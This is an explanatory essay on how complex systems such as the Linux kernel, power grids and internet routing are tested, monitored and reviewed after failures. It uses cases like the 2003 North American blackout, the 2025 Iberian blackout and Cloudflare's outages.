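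Developers disagree about how many of these bugs deserve their time. Theodore Tso, who works on file systems, wrote in July 2026 that the ones he sees require administrator rights or a deliberately corrupted disk image. He wanted syzbot to be more selective and would not support a goal of zero reported bugs. Handa argued that the kernel community was losing interest in fixing what syzbot finds, and that a minor bug in one module can stop syzbot from finding critical bugs elsewhere. A minor bug may therefore be worth fixing, but somebody still has to find the time.

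KernelCI, a shared testing project, looks for faults on real hardware. It builds, starts and tests dozens of kernel trees on well over a hundred hardware platforms, according to Copeland's *Talk to KernelCI*. Testing on real hardware can catch a driver failure on a particular board that a test on a simulated computer would miss.

Finding a regression is of little use if developers forget about it. Leemhuis wrote a program called regzbot to track reports after earlier volunteers found the work exhausting and gave up. A user or developer adds a line to an email giving the last good version and the first bad one, or the exact change that caused the regression if they know it. Regzbot then follows the replies, looks for patches that link to the report, and marks the regression as resolved when a linked fix reaches the affected series. Leemhuis uses it to spot stalled cases and prepare weekly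 reports, which Torvalds consults when deciding whether to release a version or extend testing.

This work long depended mainly on one volunteer, Leemhuis. In January 2024 he wrote that he was not happy with his tracking over the past year, and warned that regressions older than the previous development cycle might get little attention. Regzbot became part of KernelCI in May 2026. KernelCI promised to give it dedicated resources, and plans to make it more autonomous and easier for subsystem maintainers to use.

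### Untested hardware and stable updates

KernelCI tests Linux on about a hundred hardware platforms, a small sample of the machines that run it. Owners of unusual hardware are therefore often the first to run a change on that hardware.

Stable updates can also cause regressions. A fix that works in the main version can fail in an older series if maintainers copy it without other code it depends on. According to the documentation, the stable team is responsible for regressions that appear only in a stable series. But if a backported change causes the same problem in the main version, the team normally waits for developers to fix it there, so users of the stable kernel have to wait too.

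The stable series must also deliver urgent security fixes. According to Brown (2026) in *Zack's Kernel News*, Artem Tashkinov complained after a run of serious security holes in 2026 that the practice of issuing complete new point releases "fractures" under such pressure.

### Old mistakes that have to stay

The rule against regressions also protects kernel bugs that programs depend on. Torvalds treats such a bug as a feature, "however much we might dislike it". In 2011, some developers considered one of the kernel's diagnostic recording points internal, but Torvalds disagreed because PowerTOP, a tool for measuring power use, relied on it.

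Developers can sometimes remove a function but keep its interface. For example, one file that describes a running program still has fields for information the kernel no longer provides. The kernel fills them with zeros so that older programs can still read the file. Each such compromise is small, but together they require maintainers to preserve behaviour that no one would design today.

Torvalds may keep a change that causes a regression if users take a year or more to report it. By then, other users may rely on the new behaviour, and restoring the old one would break their programs. In 2024 he refused to revert a patch that was almost ten years old and said developers should treat the problem as an ordinary bug.

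### More reports and patches than people can review

AI tools have sharply increased the number of bugs that people report. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, on the reports sent to the kernel's private security list. The list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and perhaps ten a week during 2025, with low-quality AI reports accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. The project had to bring in more maintainers. Different people were also reporting the same bug, which he said had never happened before.

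Torvalds responded by taking many AI-found bugs off the private security list. If one person can find a bug with a widely available tool, others probably can too, so secrecy offers little protection and hides duplicate reports. Under the rules described in the Tom's Hardware article *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, people should send AI-found bugs openly to the relevant maintainers and must include a verified way to reproduce each one.

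The fixes have made the test period busier. LWN's *The 7.0 kernel has been released* (2026) reported that Torvalds suspected many small, late fixes might be the "new normal". TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that by August he was using the same phrase for the oversized release candidates of 7.2, and that he attributed their size to reviews by AI tools. Late fixes get less testing before release, and any of them could cause a regression.

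It is harder to tell how much of the new code AI has written. Only 31 changes in Linux 7.0 had an Assisted-by tag, but Corbet notes that many contributors leave it out. In May 2026, a change in linux-next named the program syzbot as its author, which set off warnings because a program cannot sign off a change.

If the number of changes doubles, bisection needs one extra test, but reviewers have twice as many patches to read. In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, announced that he would generally review only code in the areas he maintains. He told The Register that AI-generated work had grown from something he saw once a week to half of what he saw in review, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

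That same month, Torvalds saw a possible sign of relief in BPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel. Its lead developer had told him that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not yet reached that point.

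## Monitoring a system you cannot model

Linux developers often find out that something has broken when a user complains. Companies that run a website or a grid can measure it themselves, but they have to decide what to measure. Engineers can't put a gauge on every possible cause of failure, because there will be some that nobody has thought of. The effects on users are much less varied. A page fails to load, loads slowly or shows the wrong thing. Operators of internet services therefore start with these symptoms and then look for the cause.

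### Service level objectives and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) is a target for how well a service works over a set period. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring performance as the number of good events divided by the total number of events, such as the share of home page requests that finish within a tenth of a second. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows.

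Suppose a service has to work 99.9% of the time over 30 days. That allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, or 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in the period. A complete outage of 25 minutes would use 58% of this allowance. If the team counts requests instead of minutes, a partial outage of the same length that stops 28% of requests would use about 16%.

Engineers describe these targets by their number of nines. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of "three and a half nines", or 99.95%, which allows 21.6 minutes of failure in 30 days. Five nines allow only 26 seconds, which is too little time for a person to wake up and log in, so repairs have to be automatic.

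Google advises against aiming for 100% reliability. A team that allowed no failures could never risk changing its service. Users would hardly notice the difference between perfect and nearly perfect reliability, because their own devices and internet connections also fail. The organisation should agree in advance how the error budget, the amount of failure it allows, will affect its decisions, for example by putting repairs ahead of new features once the team has used up the budget.

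The budget also helps a team decide which problems are urgent without knowing their cause. If 2% of requests are failing and the target allows 0.1%, the team is using its budget 20 times too fast and will run through a month's allowance in 36 hours, which justifies waking someone. At a failure rate of 0.15%, the budget would last 20 days, so the problem can wait until morning.

The result depends on where the team measures. A server's log does not include requests that never reached it. A test program that loads the page from outside will catch those failures, but it may miss a fault that affects only some users. Code running in each user's browser comes closest to measuring what people experience, but the team then has to build and maintain another system to collect the results.

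Fast, apparently successful responses can still be wrong, like the bot scores of zero from Cloudflare's older software. Google suggests feeding in data whose correct output the team already knows and counting how often the system's output matches.

### State estimation

Grid operators need to know how close the grid is to its limits, because by the time customers notice a problem, the lights may be out across a region. They collect voltages, power flows and switch positions from substations at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. But some places have no meter, some meters are inaccurate, and the readings don't all come from the same moment.

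A state estimator is a program that turns these readings into one consistent picture. The "state" is the voltage at every substation and its phase angle, which describes how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage elsewhere. From these values and the properties of the lines, the program can calculate the flow on every line, including those without meters. It looks for the state x that minimises

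Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

where z_i is the reading from meter i, h_i(x) is what that meter should show if the state is x, and σ_i is the meter's typical error. Dividing by σ_i² gives accurate meters more weight.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out. The meters show 100 MW coming in, and 60 and 45 MW going out. These readings can't all be right, because a substation does not create power. If the meters are equally reliable, the best fit spreads the 5 MW discrepancy evenly, giving 101.7 MW in and 58.3 and 43.3 MW out. If the last meter showed 145 MW, the discrepancy would be far too large for ordinary error, and the estimator would need readings from elsewhere to identify the faulty meter.

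The estimator also needs an accurate map of which lines are in service. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across a large area including northern Ohio, had lacked a working estimator for most of that afternoon. At about 12:15, the estimator's results stopped matching the readings because the program still treated a disconnected line as connected. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes and corrected the error, but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch.

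Staff noticed the problem at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again. Another line, in an area overseen by a different organisation, had disconnected at 14:02, and the estimator did not receive its status automatically. MISO's operator at first mistakenly said that the line was in service. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to spread out of control. Without the estimator, MISO could not run the simulations that would have shown which further loss the grid could not survive.

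Such failures still happen. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counted ten events in 2024 in which a North American control centre lost its estimator or those simulations, up from six in 2023. The main cause was problems with the companies' models of neighbouring grids. Many companies have extended their models to detect trouble further from their own grids, but the larger models depend on more outside data, which can be wrong or out of date.

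### Phasor measurements

A phasor measurement unit records the size and phase angle of the voltage dozens of times a second and stamps each reading with the time from a satellite clock, so operators can compare angles at distant places at the same instant. The clocks have to be very accurate because a full cycle of 360 degrees takes only a sixtieth of a second on a 60 hertz grid. A clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second shifts the measured angle by 21.6 degrees.

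The difference in angle between two places shows how hard the grid is working to move power between them. For a simple line,

P = (V1 × V2 / X) × sin δ

where P is the power, V1 and V2 are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance, or opposition to alternating current, and δ is the difference in angle. Suppose two identical lines connect a power station to a city, and the angle between them is 15 degrees. If one line disconnects, X doubles. To carry the same power, sin δ also has to double, so the angle grows to about 31 degrees. An operator who sees that jump knows the connection has become much weaker, even before learning which line has gone.

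These units can also reveal oscillations. One oscillation in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 repeated every 1.7 seconds, so a control room that took a reading every four seconds could not have traced its shape.

### Route collectors

The internet has no control room, but researchers and operators can monitor its routing through public route collectors. A collector connects to routers in volunteer networks and saves the BGP announcements they send. The two main projects are RouteViews at the University of Oregon and the Routing Information Service (RIS) of RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and nearby regions. *Martians Among Us* (2025) counted 42 RouteViews collectors and 26 RIS collectors. Many RIS collectors are at exchange points, where large numbers of networks connect to one another. According to *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025), the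 projects typically save full routing tables every few hours and logs of changes every few minutes, and also offer almost live feeds.

An operator can use these feeds to see which routes other networks have to its prefixes, which its own routers cannot show. But a collector receives only the routes that reach the networks connected to it, so a false route that stays within one region may never appear in the feeds.

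Chen and colleagues searched the routing tables of more than 370 routers for hijacks hidden from their victims. Which hijacks they could see depended on the routers they used and kept changing. Two months of data produced 1,393 possible incidents, of which 318 remained after they checked them against address registries and other records.

### The alarm failure in Ohio

FirstEnergy, the electricity company that supplied Cleveland and Akron, lost its control room alarms on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it until its memory buffers overflowed. The company had no alarm to warn staff that the alarm program had stopped.

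At 14:41 the main computer running the alarm program failed. A backup automatically took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the computer staff, who began repairs without telling the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main computer. Its diagnostic check showed that all the expected programs were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running, but it was still stalled and produced no alarms.

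The control room had other clues. Screens that normally refreshed every few seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because they kept repeating the last valid reading. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, phoned to say a shared line had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm about it and dismissed the report.

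Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three 345 kV lines. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, but each touched a tree the company had allowed to grow too tall. After the first loss, the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, but the operators did not know the line was out. They did not tell the computer staff about the missing alarms until 15:42. By 15:46, probably only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, and even that might have been too late.

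FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. A monitoring system can distinguish a quiet day from a broken alarm by sending a test alarm every minute and alerting someone by a separate route if the test does not arrive. The test has to reach the operator's screen, because a check that the program is running, like the one at 15:08, does not show that alarms are getting through.

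NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a standard that federal regulators approved in 2016, requires reliability coordinators such as MISO to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. They must also have procedures for judging the quality of their data and showing operators how good it is.

NERC recorded 27 events in 2024 in which an operator completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. In one case, staff replacing a failed satellite clock set up the time service incorrectly. Between 2020 and 2024, losses of some or all control room functions lasted 77 minutes on average, but those functions were still available 99.992% of the time. Operators who know about a failure can also ask their neighbours for readings or send staff to substations. FirstEnergy had about an hour and a half between its last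 alarm and 15:46, but for most of that time its operators did not know they needed to do either.

During an outage of Google's cloud service on 12 June 2025, the first notice on its public status page appeared about an hour after the crashes began, because the page depended on the systems that had failed. According to Google's incident report, reposted by its customer Ventrata, some customers had also put their monitoring on Google's cloud and received no warning from it.

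### Gray failure

A monitor can also work as designed and still miss a fault that users notice. Huang and colleagues named this gray failure in 2017. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) summarises their account, in which a component gets worse while failure detectors still report it as healthy. Huang's team attributed most cloud incidents to gray failure. Its defining feature is "differential observability", meaning that the application using a component and the system monitoring it get different results.

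*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a server that replies to every network test and returns a success code to health checks, but runs real work extremely slowly because it has a faulty processor core or is short of memory. The health check misses the problem because it requires very little work from the server.

One faulty server that passes its health checks can affect many users. Suppose a service has 100 servers, and each page needs data from 20 of them, chosen at random. If one server is slow, 20% of pages will be slow, even though all 100 pass their health checks. A server that rejects requests immediately can do even more damage, because it looks idle and the load balancer may send it more requests.

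Finding the responsible component can take a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a study by Gunawi and colleagues of 101 reports of hardware that had slowed down without stopping. Some diagnoses took hundreds of hours. One fault often caused another of a different kind, which led engineers away from the source.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* argues that better failure detectors cannot solve the problem, because different parts of the system will always have different information. That seems right for detectors that rely on a machine's reports of its own health. But operators can also record how long real requests take and compare each server with others doing the same work. A server that passes its health checks but takes ten times as long as the others to respond is probably faulty, whatever the cause.

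### Route leaks that last less than a second

Several public services search data from route collectors for route leaks. Jared Mauch built the first free one in 2007. It uses a short list of very large networks that buy service from nobody and exchange traffic with one another as peers. A proper route crosses at most one link between peers, so it can include at most two of these networks. Mauch's program reports a leak if it finds three in the same route. Cloudflare Radar, a newer service, estimates the commercial relationship between each pair of networks, so it can catch many more leaks.

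Both services judge each announcement on its own. Doug Madory argues in APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) that many, perhaps most, of the leaks on Cloudflare Radar last only a moment and have little or no effect on traffic.

When a route is no longer available, each router falls back on its next best one. That route may depend on the same lost connection. If so, a neighbour soon withdraws it and the router tries another. While thousands of routers do this at once, some briefly use routes they would normally never choose, including leaked ones.

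On 31 March 2026, the prefix 193.201.241.0/24 began to disappear from part of the internet. The table shows what one network, AS 6057, announced to a collector. The last number in each path is the origin.

| Time (UTC) | Path announced | Time until the next message |
|---|---|---|
| 13:08:33.10 | 6057 6461 8717 41730 | 27 seconds |
| 13:09:00.07 | 6057 6461 **3257 48452 8262** 8717 41730 | 0.9 seconds |
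| 13:09:00.98 | 6057 6461 8717 41730 | 23 seconds |
| 13:09:24.43 | 6057 6461 **3257 48452 8262** 8717 41730 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 13:09:24.43 | 6057 2914 3356 8717 41730 | 5.5 minutes |
| 13:14:57.50 | Route withdrawn | |

AS 48452 received a route from AS 8262 and wrongly passed it to AS 3257. Radar reported this as a leak, which was correct by its own definition, but AS 6057 announced the leaked path for less than a second in total. Another leak in Madory's article lasted almost a minute, so there is no sharp boundary between a momentary leak and a real one. Madory suggests that services should track how long a leaked route lasts and how far it spreads before treating it as disruptive.

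Madory had made a similar argument at a conference in Nepal in 2018, in response to a talk that counted leaks in the thousands. Alexander Azimov, who helped design ASPA and RFC 9234, agreed that most of those leaks were harmless, but pointed out that a momentary leak shows that a network has no filter to stop that route, so a larger and longer leak could follow the same path later. He wanted services to alert the network responsible so that it could add the missing filter. An engineer on night duty can safely ignore the leak in the table, but the operators of AS 48452 have a reason to check their export rules.

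### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a system handles a million events a day, ten of which are faults, and the detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. Each day it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about ten faults.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

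Only about ten of the roughly 1,000 alarms each day are real. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 84 hours, which is more than ten people can manage in eight-hour shifts. Operators will start to skim the alarms and may miss the real faults.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because catching every fault would add only one true alarm every ten days. To make half the alarms real, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. Alternatively, it could add a second check. If that check also catches 99% of real faults but passes only 1% of the false alarms, about ten true and ten false alarms would remain each day. This works only if their errors differ. Two detectors that rely on the same outdated list of network relationships will tend to raise the same false alarms.

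Real routing data is even more lopsided. *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (2026) describes 232 hijacks and leaks reported on 13 public mailing lists. The BGP updates from the twelve hours before and after each incident totaled 15.7 billion messages, or about 68 million per incident. This is only a rough guide to how rare real faults are, because one incident can produce many messages and people do not report every incident.

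### What makes a signal trustworthy

A signal is most useful when it does not depend on the thing it monitors. FirstEnergy's neighbours still received accurate data about its grid after its own alarms had stopped, so their phone calls deserved more weight than the absence of alarms on its screens. But independent systems have faults too, as Cloudflare's engineers found when their separately hosted status page misled them in November 2025.

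Operators also need to know what is normal. On 2 January 2026, Cloudflare Radar recorded route leaks by CANTV, Venezuela's state-run internet provider, hours before American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. A security newsletter suggested the two might be connected. Herdes's *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* found eleven such leaks by CANTV since the beginning of December. CANTV had also repeated its own network number in many of the leaked paths, which makes a route longer and less likely to be chosen. Someone trying to intercept traffic would want the opposite. Herdes could not rule out an attack but thought loose export rules were the more likely explanation.

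Finally, the signal has to reach someone who can understand it and act in time. In 2003, MISO received signals that switches on FirstEnergy's lines had opened, but its operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the signals. At about 15:33, AEP's operator identified a dangerous overload that could follow another line failure. AEP could not reduce the flow alone, so it asked PJM, the organisation that oversaw its area, to arrange cuts in power transfers. They were still discussing the options at 15:41, when the line they wanted to relieve touched a tree and disconnected.

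## What incident reviews find and change

An incident review is a structured inquiry after a failure into what happened, why people's actions made sense to them at the time, and what to change. Operators of grown systems need these reviews because failures often expose connections that nobody knew about. Engineers in a control room have minutes to work out what is going wrong, usually with only part of the evidence, while investigators have months and can gather records from every company involved. But a review helps prevent failures only if somebody acts on it, and some of the largest grid inquiries repeated the findings of earlier ones.

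### Reviewing an outage step by step

Canva, an online design service, published a detailed account of an outage that the software engineer Lorin Hochstein later analysed on the blog Surfing Complexity. The case is a useful example of what each step of a review can find.

Investigators first preserve the data. Many systems overwrite their logs after a few days, and restarting a crashed machine erases whatever was in its memory.

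They then build a timeline. Canva's began when it released a new version of its editor page, which contained no relevant fault. Users' browsers fetched the new files through Cloudflare. An outdated rule was sending some traffic between Virginia and Singapore over the public internet instead of Cloudflare's private links, so one file took about 20 minutes to arrive. More than 270,000 requests from South-East Asia waited for it. At 09:07 UTC they all finished at once, and the browsers began sending Canva's own systems 1.5 million requests a second, three times the usual peak. The programs handling these requests ran out of memory, and Linux shut all of them down within two minutes. Engineers tried to start more copies, but those failed too. At 09:29 they blocked all traffic so that the programs could restart, and by 10:04 they had let everyone back in.

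Next, the reviewers ask why each action made sense at the time. Canva's release system stops a rollout when errors rise, but it recorded no errors because the waiting requests had not failed. The engineers also knew of a fault that was slowing their systems, but they underestimated it and sent the fix through the normal release process, where it was still waiting on the day of the outage. That choice was reasonable because they didn't know a surge was coming.

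The reviewers can then list the conditions that contributed, including the outdated rule, the requests all finishing at once, the known slowdown, and equipment that kept opening new connections to overloaded programs.

Finally, the organisation decides what to change, assigns each task to a named person, and later checks that it has been done. Canva began writing instructions for blocking traffic and restoring it gradually. These would help in almost any overload, whereas correcting the outdated rule removes only one possible cause.

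### The case against a single root cause

Many organisations expect a review to name one root cause. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, called this "fundamentally wrong" in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argued that well-defended systems fail only when several faults combine, each necessary for the accident but none sufficient alone. In his view, choosing one fault satisfies a social need to blame something specific and does not reflect how the failure happened.

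John Allspaw, who ran operations for large websites, recommended the argument to other web engineers in Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009). He agreed with it completely but expected the point about root causes to be controversial.

Simple arithmetic supports Cook. Suppose an accident needs four independent conditions, with probabilities p1 to p4 of being present at a given moment. The chance that all four are present is

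p1 × p2 × p3 × p4

If each of the four probabilities is one in ten, their product is one in 10,000. Halving any one of them halves the risk of an accident, so the calculation gives no reason to call one condition the real cause. It makes more sense to ask which condition is easiest to remove and which would also contribute to other accidents.

Cook also warned that hindsight makes the warning signs look more obvious to reviewers than they did to the people involved. This leads to remedies that block the last mistake, such as an extra approval step. Cook thought these did little good, because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing and an identical accident is already very unlikely. The extra steps also make the system more complex.

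David Woods uses the term "competence envelope" for the range of situations a system can handle. Hochstein points out that most changes after an incident widen this envelope to include the latest failure. Helping people cope with situations outside the envelope takes different work, such as giving them flexible controls and time to learn them. Canva's engineers recovered because they could use Cloudflare's firewall in a way they had probably never tried.

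### Blame and responsibility

In a blameless review, the organisation promises not to punish people for honest mistakes, because it needs them to describe what they did and saw. An engineer who expects to be fired for mistyping a command has good reason to hide it. Reviewers therefore ask what the engineer's screen showed rather than why the engineer was careless. In 2003, FirstEnergy's computer staff checked that every program was running and wrongly concluded that they had repaired the alarms. Disciplining them would not have fixed the inadequate check.

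However, this approach can blur responsibility. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow into the path of its power lines, which was a maintenance failure rather than a mistake made under pressure. If a review lists the trees as one condition among many, the managers responsible for them may face no consequences. A company can also use the absence of a single cause as a defence. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Spain's grid operator denied any wrongdoing after the inquiry into the blackout, although the inquiry had identified the manual switching of the operator's reactors as one of the factors.

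Cook argues that organisations are often vague about how much risk to accept for the sake of output. Front-line staff then have to decide, and they take the blame afterwards, so his argument does not excuse managers. Protecting staff who report honest mistakes is compatible with holding companies to rules they knew in advance. North America's grid had such rules in 2003, but nobody could enforce them in most of the United States.

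### From the 2003 blackout to enforceable rules

The day after the 2003 blackout, the American president and the Canadian prime minister ordered a joint inquiry. It found four groups of causes, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2004) summarised as inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate support from the organisations overseeing reliability. The inquiry also found seven violations of NERC's reliability standards, which were then voluntary.

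The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout "could have been prevented". Its first recommendation was to make reliability standards compulsory, with substantial penalties. The idea was not new, but NERC's *Milestones* records that earlier failures had led to much weaker measures.

| Year | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
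| 1965 | A blackout affects 30 million people in the United States and Canada. | The industry founds NERC in 1968 to maintain voluntary guides. |
| 1977 | New York City loses power. | Congress lets the government propose voluntary standards, but the government never does. |
| 1996 | Two large blackouts hit the western United States. | Some western companies agree to pay fines if they break certain rules. |
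| 1997 | Two expert groups study reliability. | Both recommend compulsory rules and a new law. |
| 2003 | A blackout affects 50 million people. | Congress passes the law in 2005, and the first standards become enforceable in 2007. |

NERC's board had called for compulsory rules in 1992, so the 2003 inquiry mattered mainly because it led politicians to adopt them. Ontario had already made NERC's rules compulsory in May 2002, but this did not protect it from a failure that began in Ohio.

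The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided for a single body to write and enforce the standards, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC had meanwhile rewritten its old policies as 90 measurable standards. It added 12 more and in 2006 submitted all 102 for approval. FERC approved 83, which took effect on 18 June 2007, according to FERC (2020). Companies that broke them could now face fines of up to $1 million a day.

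The inquiry found that the causes of the blackout were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier ones, so the two governments kept the task force in place to track its 46 recommendations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) found progress on all of them, but uneven results. Canada's nuclear regulator had its new backup generator working within a year of the blackout. The 14 recommendations about institutions had 24 parts, ten of which were unfinished after three years.

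The task force also defined "implemented" generously. For work that would never be complete, such as improving training, it required substantial progress, a plan with a timetable, and an authority to oversee the work. Meeting these criteria shows that an organisation has taken a recommendation seriously, but not that the change has made blackouts less likely.

### The Iberian panel

European law requires an expert inquiry after a blackout as large as the one in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E set up the panel two weeks after the blackout, and it met 16 times. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) names the panel's 49 members, who came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. The leaders, Klaus Kaschnitz and Richárd Balog, worked for the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not directly affected. ENTSO-E reports that the smaller panel on the Czech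 incident of July 2025 followed the same rule of choosing leaders from operators that were not directly affected.

The Spanish, Portuguese and French operators also had members on the panel. They knew their own networks and held much of the data, but they had a stake in the findings. Having outsiders lead the panel reduces this problem while keeping the operators' knowledge.

The panel first published a factual report, in October 2025, which described what had happened but gave no causes or recommendations. It then analysed the causes and published the final report in March 2026. There is a good argument for settling the facts first, because investigators who begin with an explanation tend to look for evidence that fits it. But doing so delays the recommendations, and Spain and Portugal waited almost 11 months for the 22 in the final report.

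ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the causes of the blackout as a tree, with lines connecting each event to the conditions that contributed to it. The tree traces the collapse back to the cascade of generators disconnecting, then to the rapid rise in voltage, and then to conditions such as the manual switching of reactors. The briefing describes this as "not a single root cause" and adds that the panel did not intend to assign liability, which is a matter for national authorities.

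Modern Power Systems reported in October 2025 that the panel did not know why two groups of plants near Badajoz had disconnected, or what caused most of the disconnections in the seconds that followed. The final report treats these events as part of the overvoltage cascade, but some disconnections before the blackout remained unexplained. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that fault recordings were missing. The owners of the plants concerned all told the panel that they had none. Some of the available recordings had timestamps too inaccurate to put events in order, and the panel warned that its timeline might leave out further disconnections.

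*Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (ECO News, 2026) reports that operators in Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but that the panel had more difficulty obtaining data from other companies in Spain. Paul McArdle of WattClarity questioned how complete the cause tree could be, while Álvaro de la Puente Gil, an electrical engineer at the University of León, told Science Media Centre Spain that the data and methods were generally sound. Both can be right, because the panel had plenty of evidence that the voltage rose and that generators disconnected, but without recordings it could not tell whether a particular plant had obeyed the rules.

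Investigators cannot recover data that was never recorded. In 2004 the American and Canadian inquiry recommended making recorders with synchronised clocks compulsory, but more than 20 years later investigators in Spain had to work without them.

### Public accounts and confidential ones

Internet companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about an outage. Cloudflare published a full account of its January 2026 route leak within days, including the faulty rule. Petach (2026), in *When it even happens to the best of us*, praised the account on a mailing list for network engineers as a model report that others could learn from without making the same mistake. Another engineer, Jason Livingood, thought such openness was easier in an unregulated market. He wrote that companies that risk penalties from a regulator "often can only concede there was an outage".

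A weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses which incidents to describe and what to leave out. Cloudflare, for example, left the leaked routes out of its 2020 account.

NERC runs a permanent programme to study disturbances on North America's grid. *Event Analysis* explains that NERC staff work with the companies and regional bodies to find the causes, track the corrections and publish lessons for the rest of the industry. The lessons since 2010 are public. Two that NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced in June concerned a control system that switched to its backup and a loss of telecommunications caused by poor supervision of contractors. Both are relevant to many other companies, which also have backup systems and contractors.

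The full reports are harder to obtain. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, requires readers of its *Event Analysis & Brief Reports* to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies may be franker when they know the public won't see the details, but outsiders then can't check whether the published lesson is the most important one.

### Cloudflare's enforced rules

Engineers forget lessons, and new engineers may never hear them. After its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare collected its engineering rules in what it calls the Codex. An expert proposes a standard, and once colleagues have discussed and approved it, the company reduces it to a short rule with a link to the reasons. AI programs check every proposed code change against these rules, and a person must do an extra review of any change that may break one.

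One rule now forbids `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. This instruction in the Rust programming language takes the result of an operation and stops the program if the operation has failed. Programmers use it when they are confident that a failure can't happen. Cloudflare's software used it while loading the Bot Management file in November, so the oversized file stopped the program. Under the rule, programmers have to decide what the program should do when an operation fails. A broader rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state.

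Cloudflare believes these rules would have stopped both outages before release. That is plausible, but its engineers wrote them knowing exactly what had failed. The rules are probably more useful for helping reviewers find the same careless assumption, which may exist in hundreds of other places, before it causes an outage. They give less protection against kinds of mistakes nobody has yet described. The faulty routing rule of January 2026, for example, did not involve `.unwrap()`.

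Cloudflare uses "prevents" tickets to track tasks meant to stop an incident from happening again, and it also made the backlog of these tickets more visible within the company. This addresses a simpler weakness of reviews, where people agree on a repair and then move on to other work.

### Ten years of frozen power stations

American power stations have repeatedly failed in cold weather, and investigators have recommended much the same remedy several times, which makes these failures a good test of what reviews achieve. After a freeze in Texas in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended standards for protecting power stations against the cold. Utility Dive reports that NERC declined to write them and the recommendations became voluntary. Cold weather threatened the grid again in 2014 and 2018.

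In February 2021, another freeze cut off power to millions of people in Texas and the Midwest. According to FERC, 1,045 generating units broke down, reduced their output or failed to start, which removed 61,800 MW of generation. Frozen components and fuel problems were again the main causes. Richard Glick, FERC's chairman at the time, said the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on" and promised that the new report would not be ignored.

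This time NERC introduced mandatory standards. Owners whose plants freeze must write a plan to fix the problem, and NERC (2025) found that such plans covered about 3% of winter capacity. Owners can also declare that no commercially viable protection exists. Most who did so ran wind or solar plants, probably because ice forms on turbine blades and snow covers panels.

The results so far are encouraging but hard to interpret. NERC found that unplanned outages in the winter of 2024–25 were "consistent with historical performance", which suggests no general improvement. But according to NERC, a joint review of that January's storms found that grid operators had prepared better, and FERC's new chairman, Mark Christie, credited the lessons of earlier disasters. FERC reports that a later review of Winter Storms Fern and Gianna in early 2026 found about as many generator outages as in January 2025,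 but fewer problems than in earlier winter storms. The review listed the new standards as one of several reasons for the improvement.

Robb (2026), the head of NERC, told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* that the outages during Winter Storm Fern were far smaller than those of 2021 and of a severe storm in 2022. He attributed this to years of preparing power stations for winter. But the storm was also less cold than forecast, and demand fell because many schools and businesses closed. The government also issued 20 emergency orders to help keep the grid supplied. Nobody can observe the same storm without the winter-preparation standards, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

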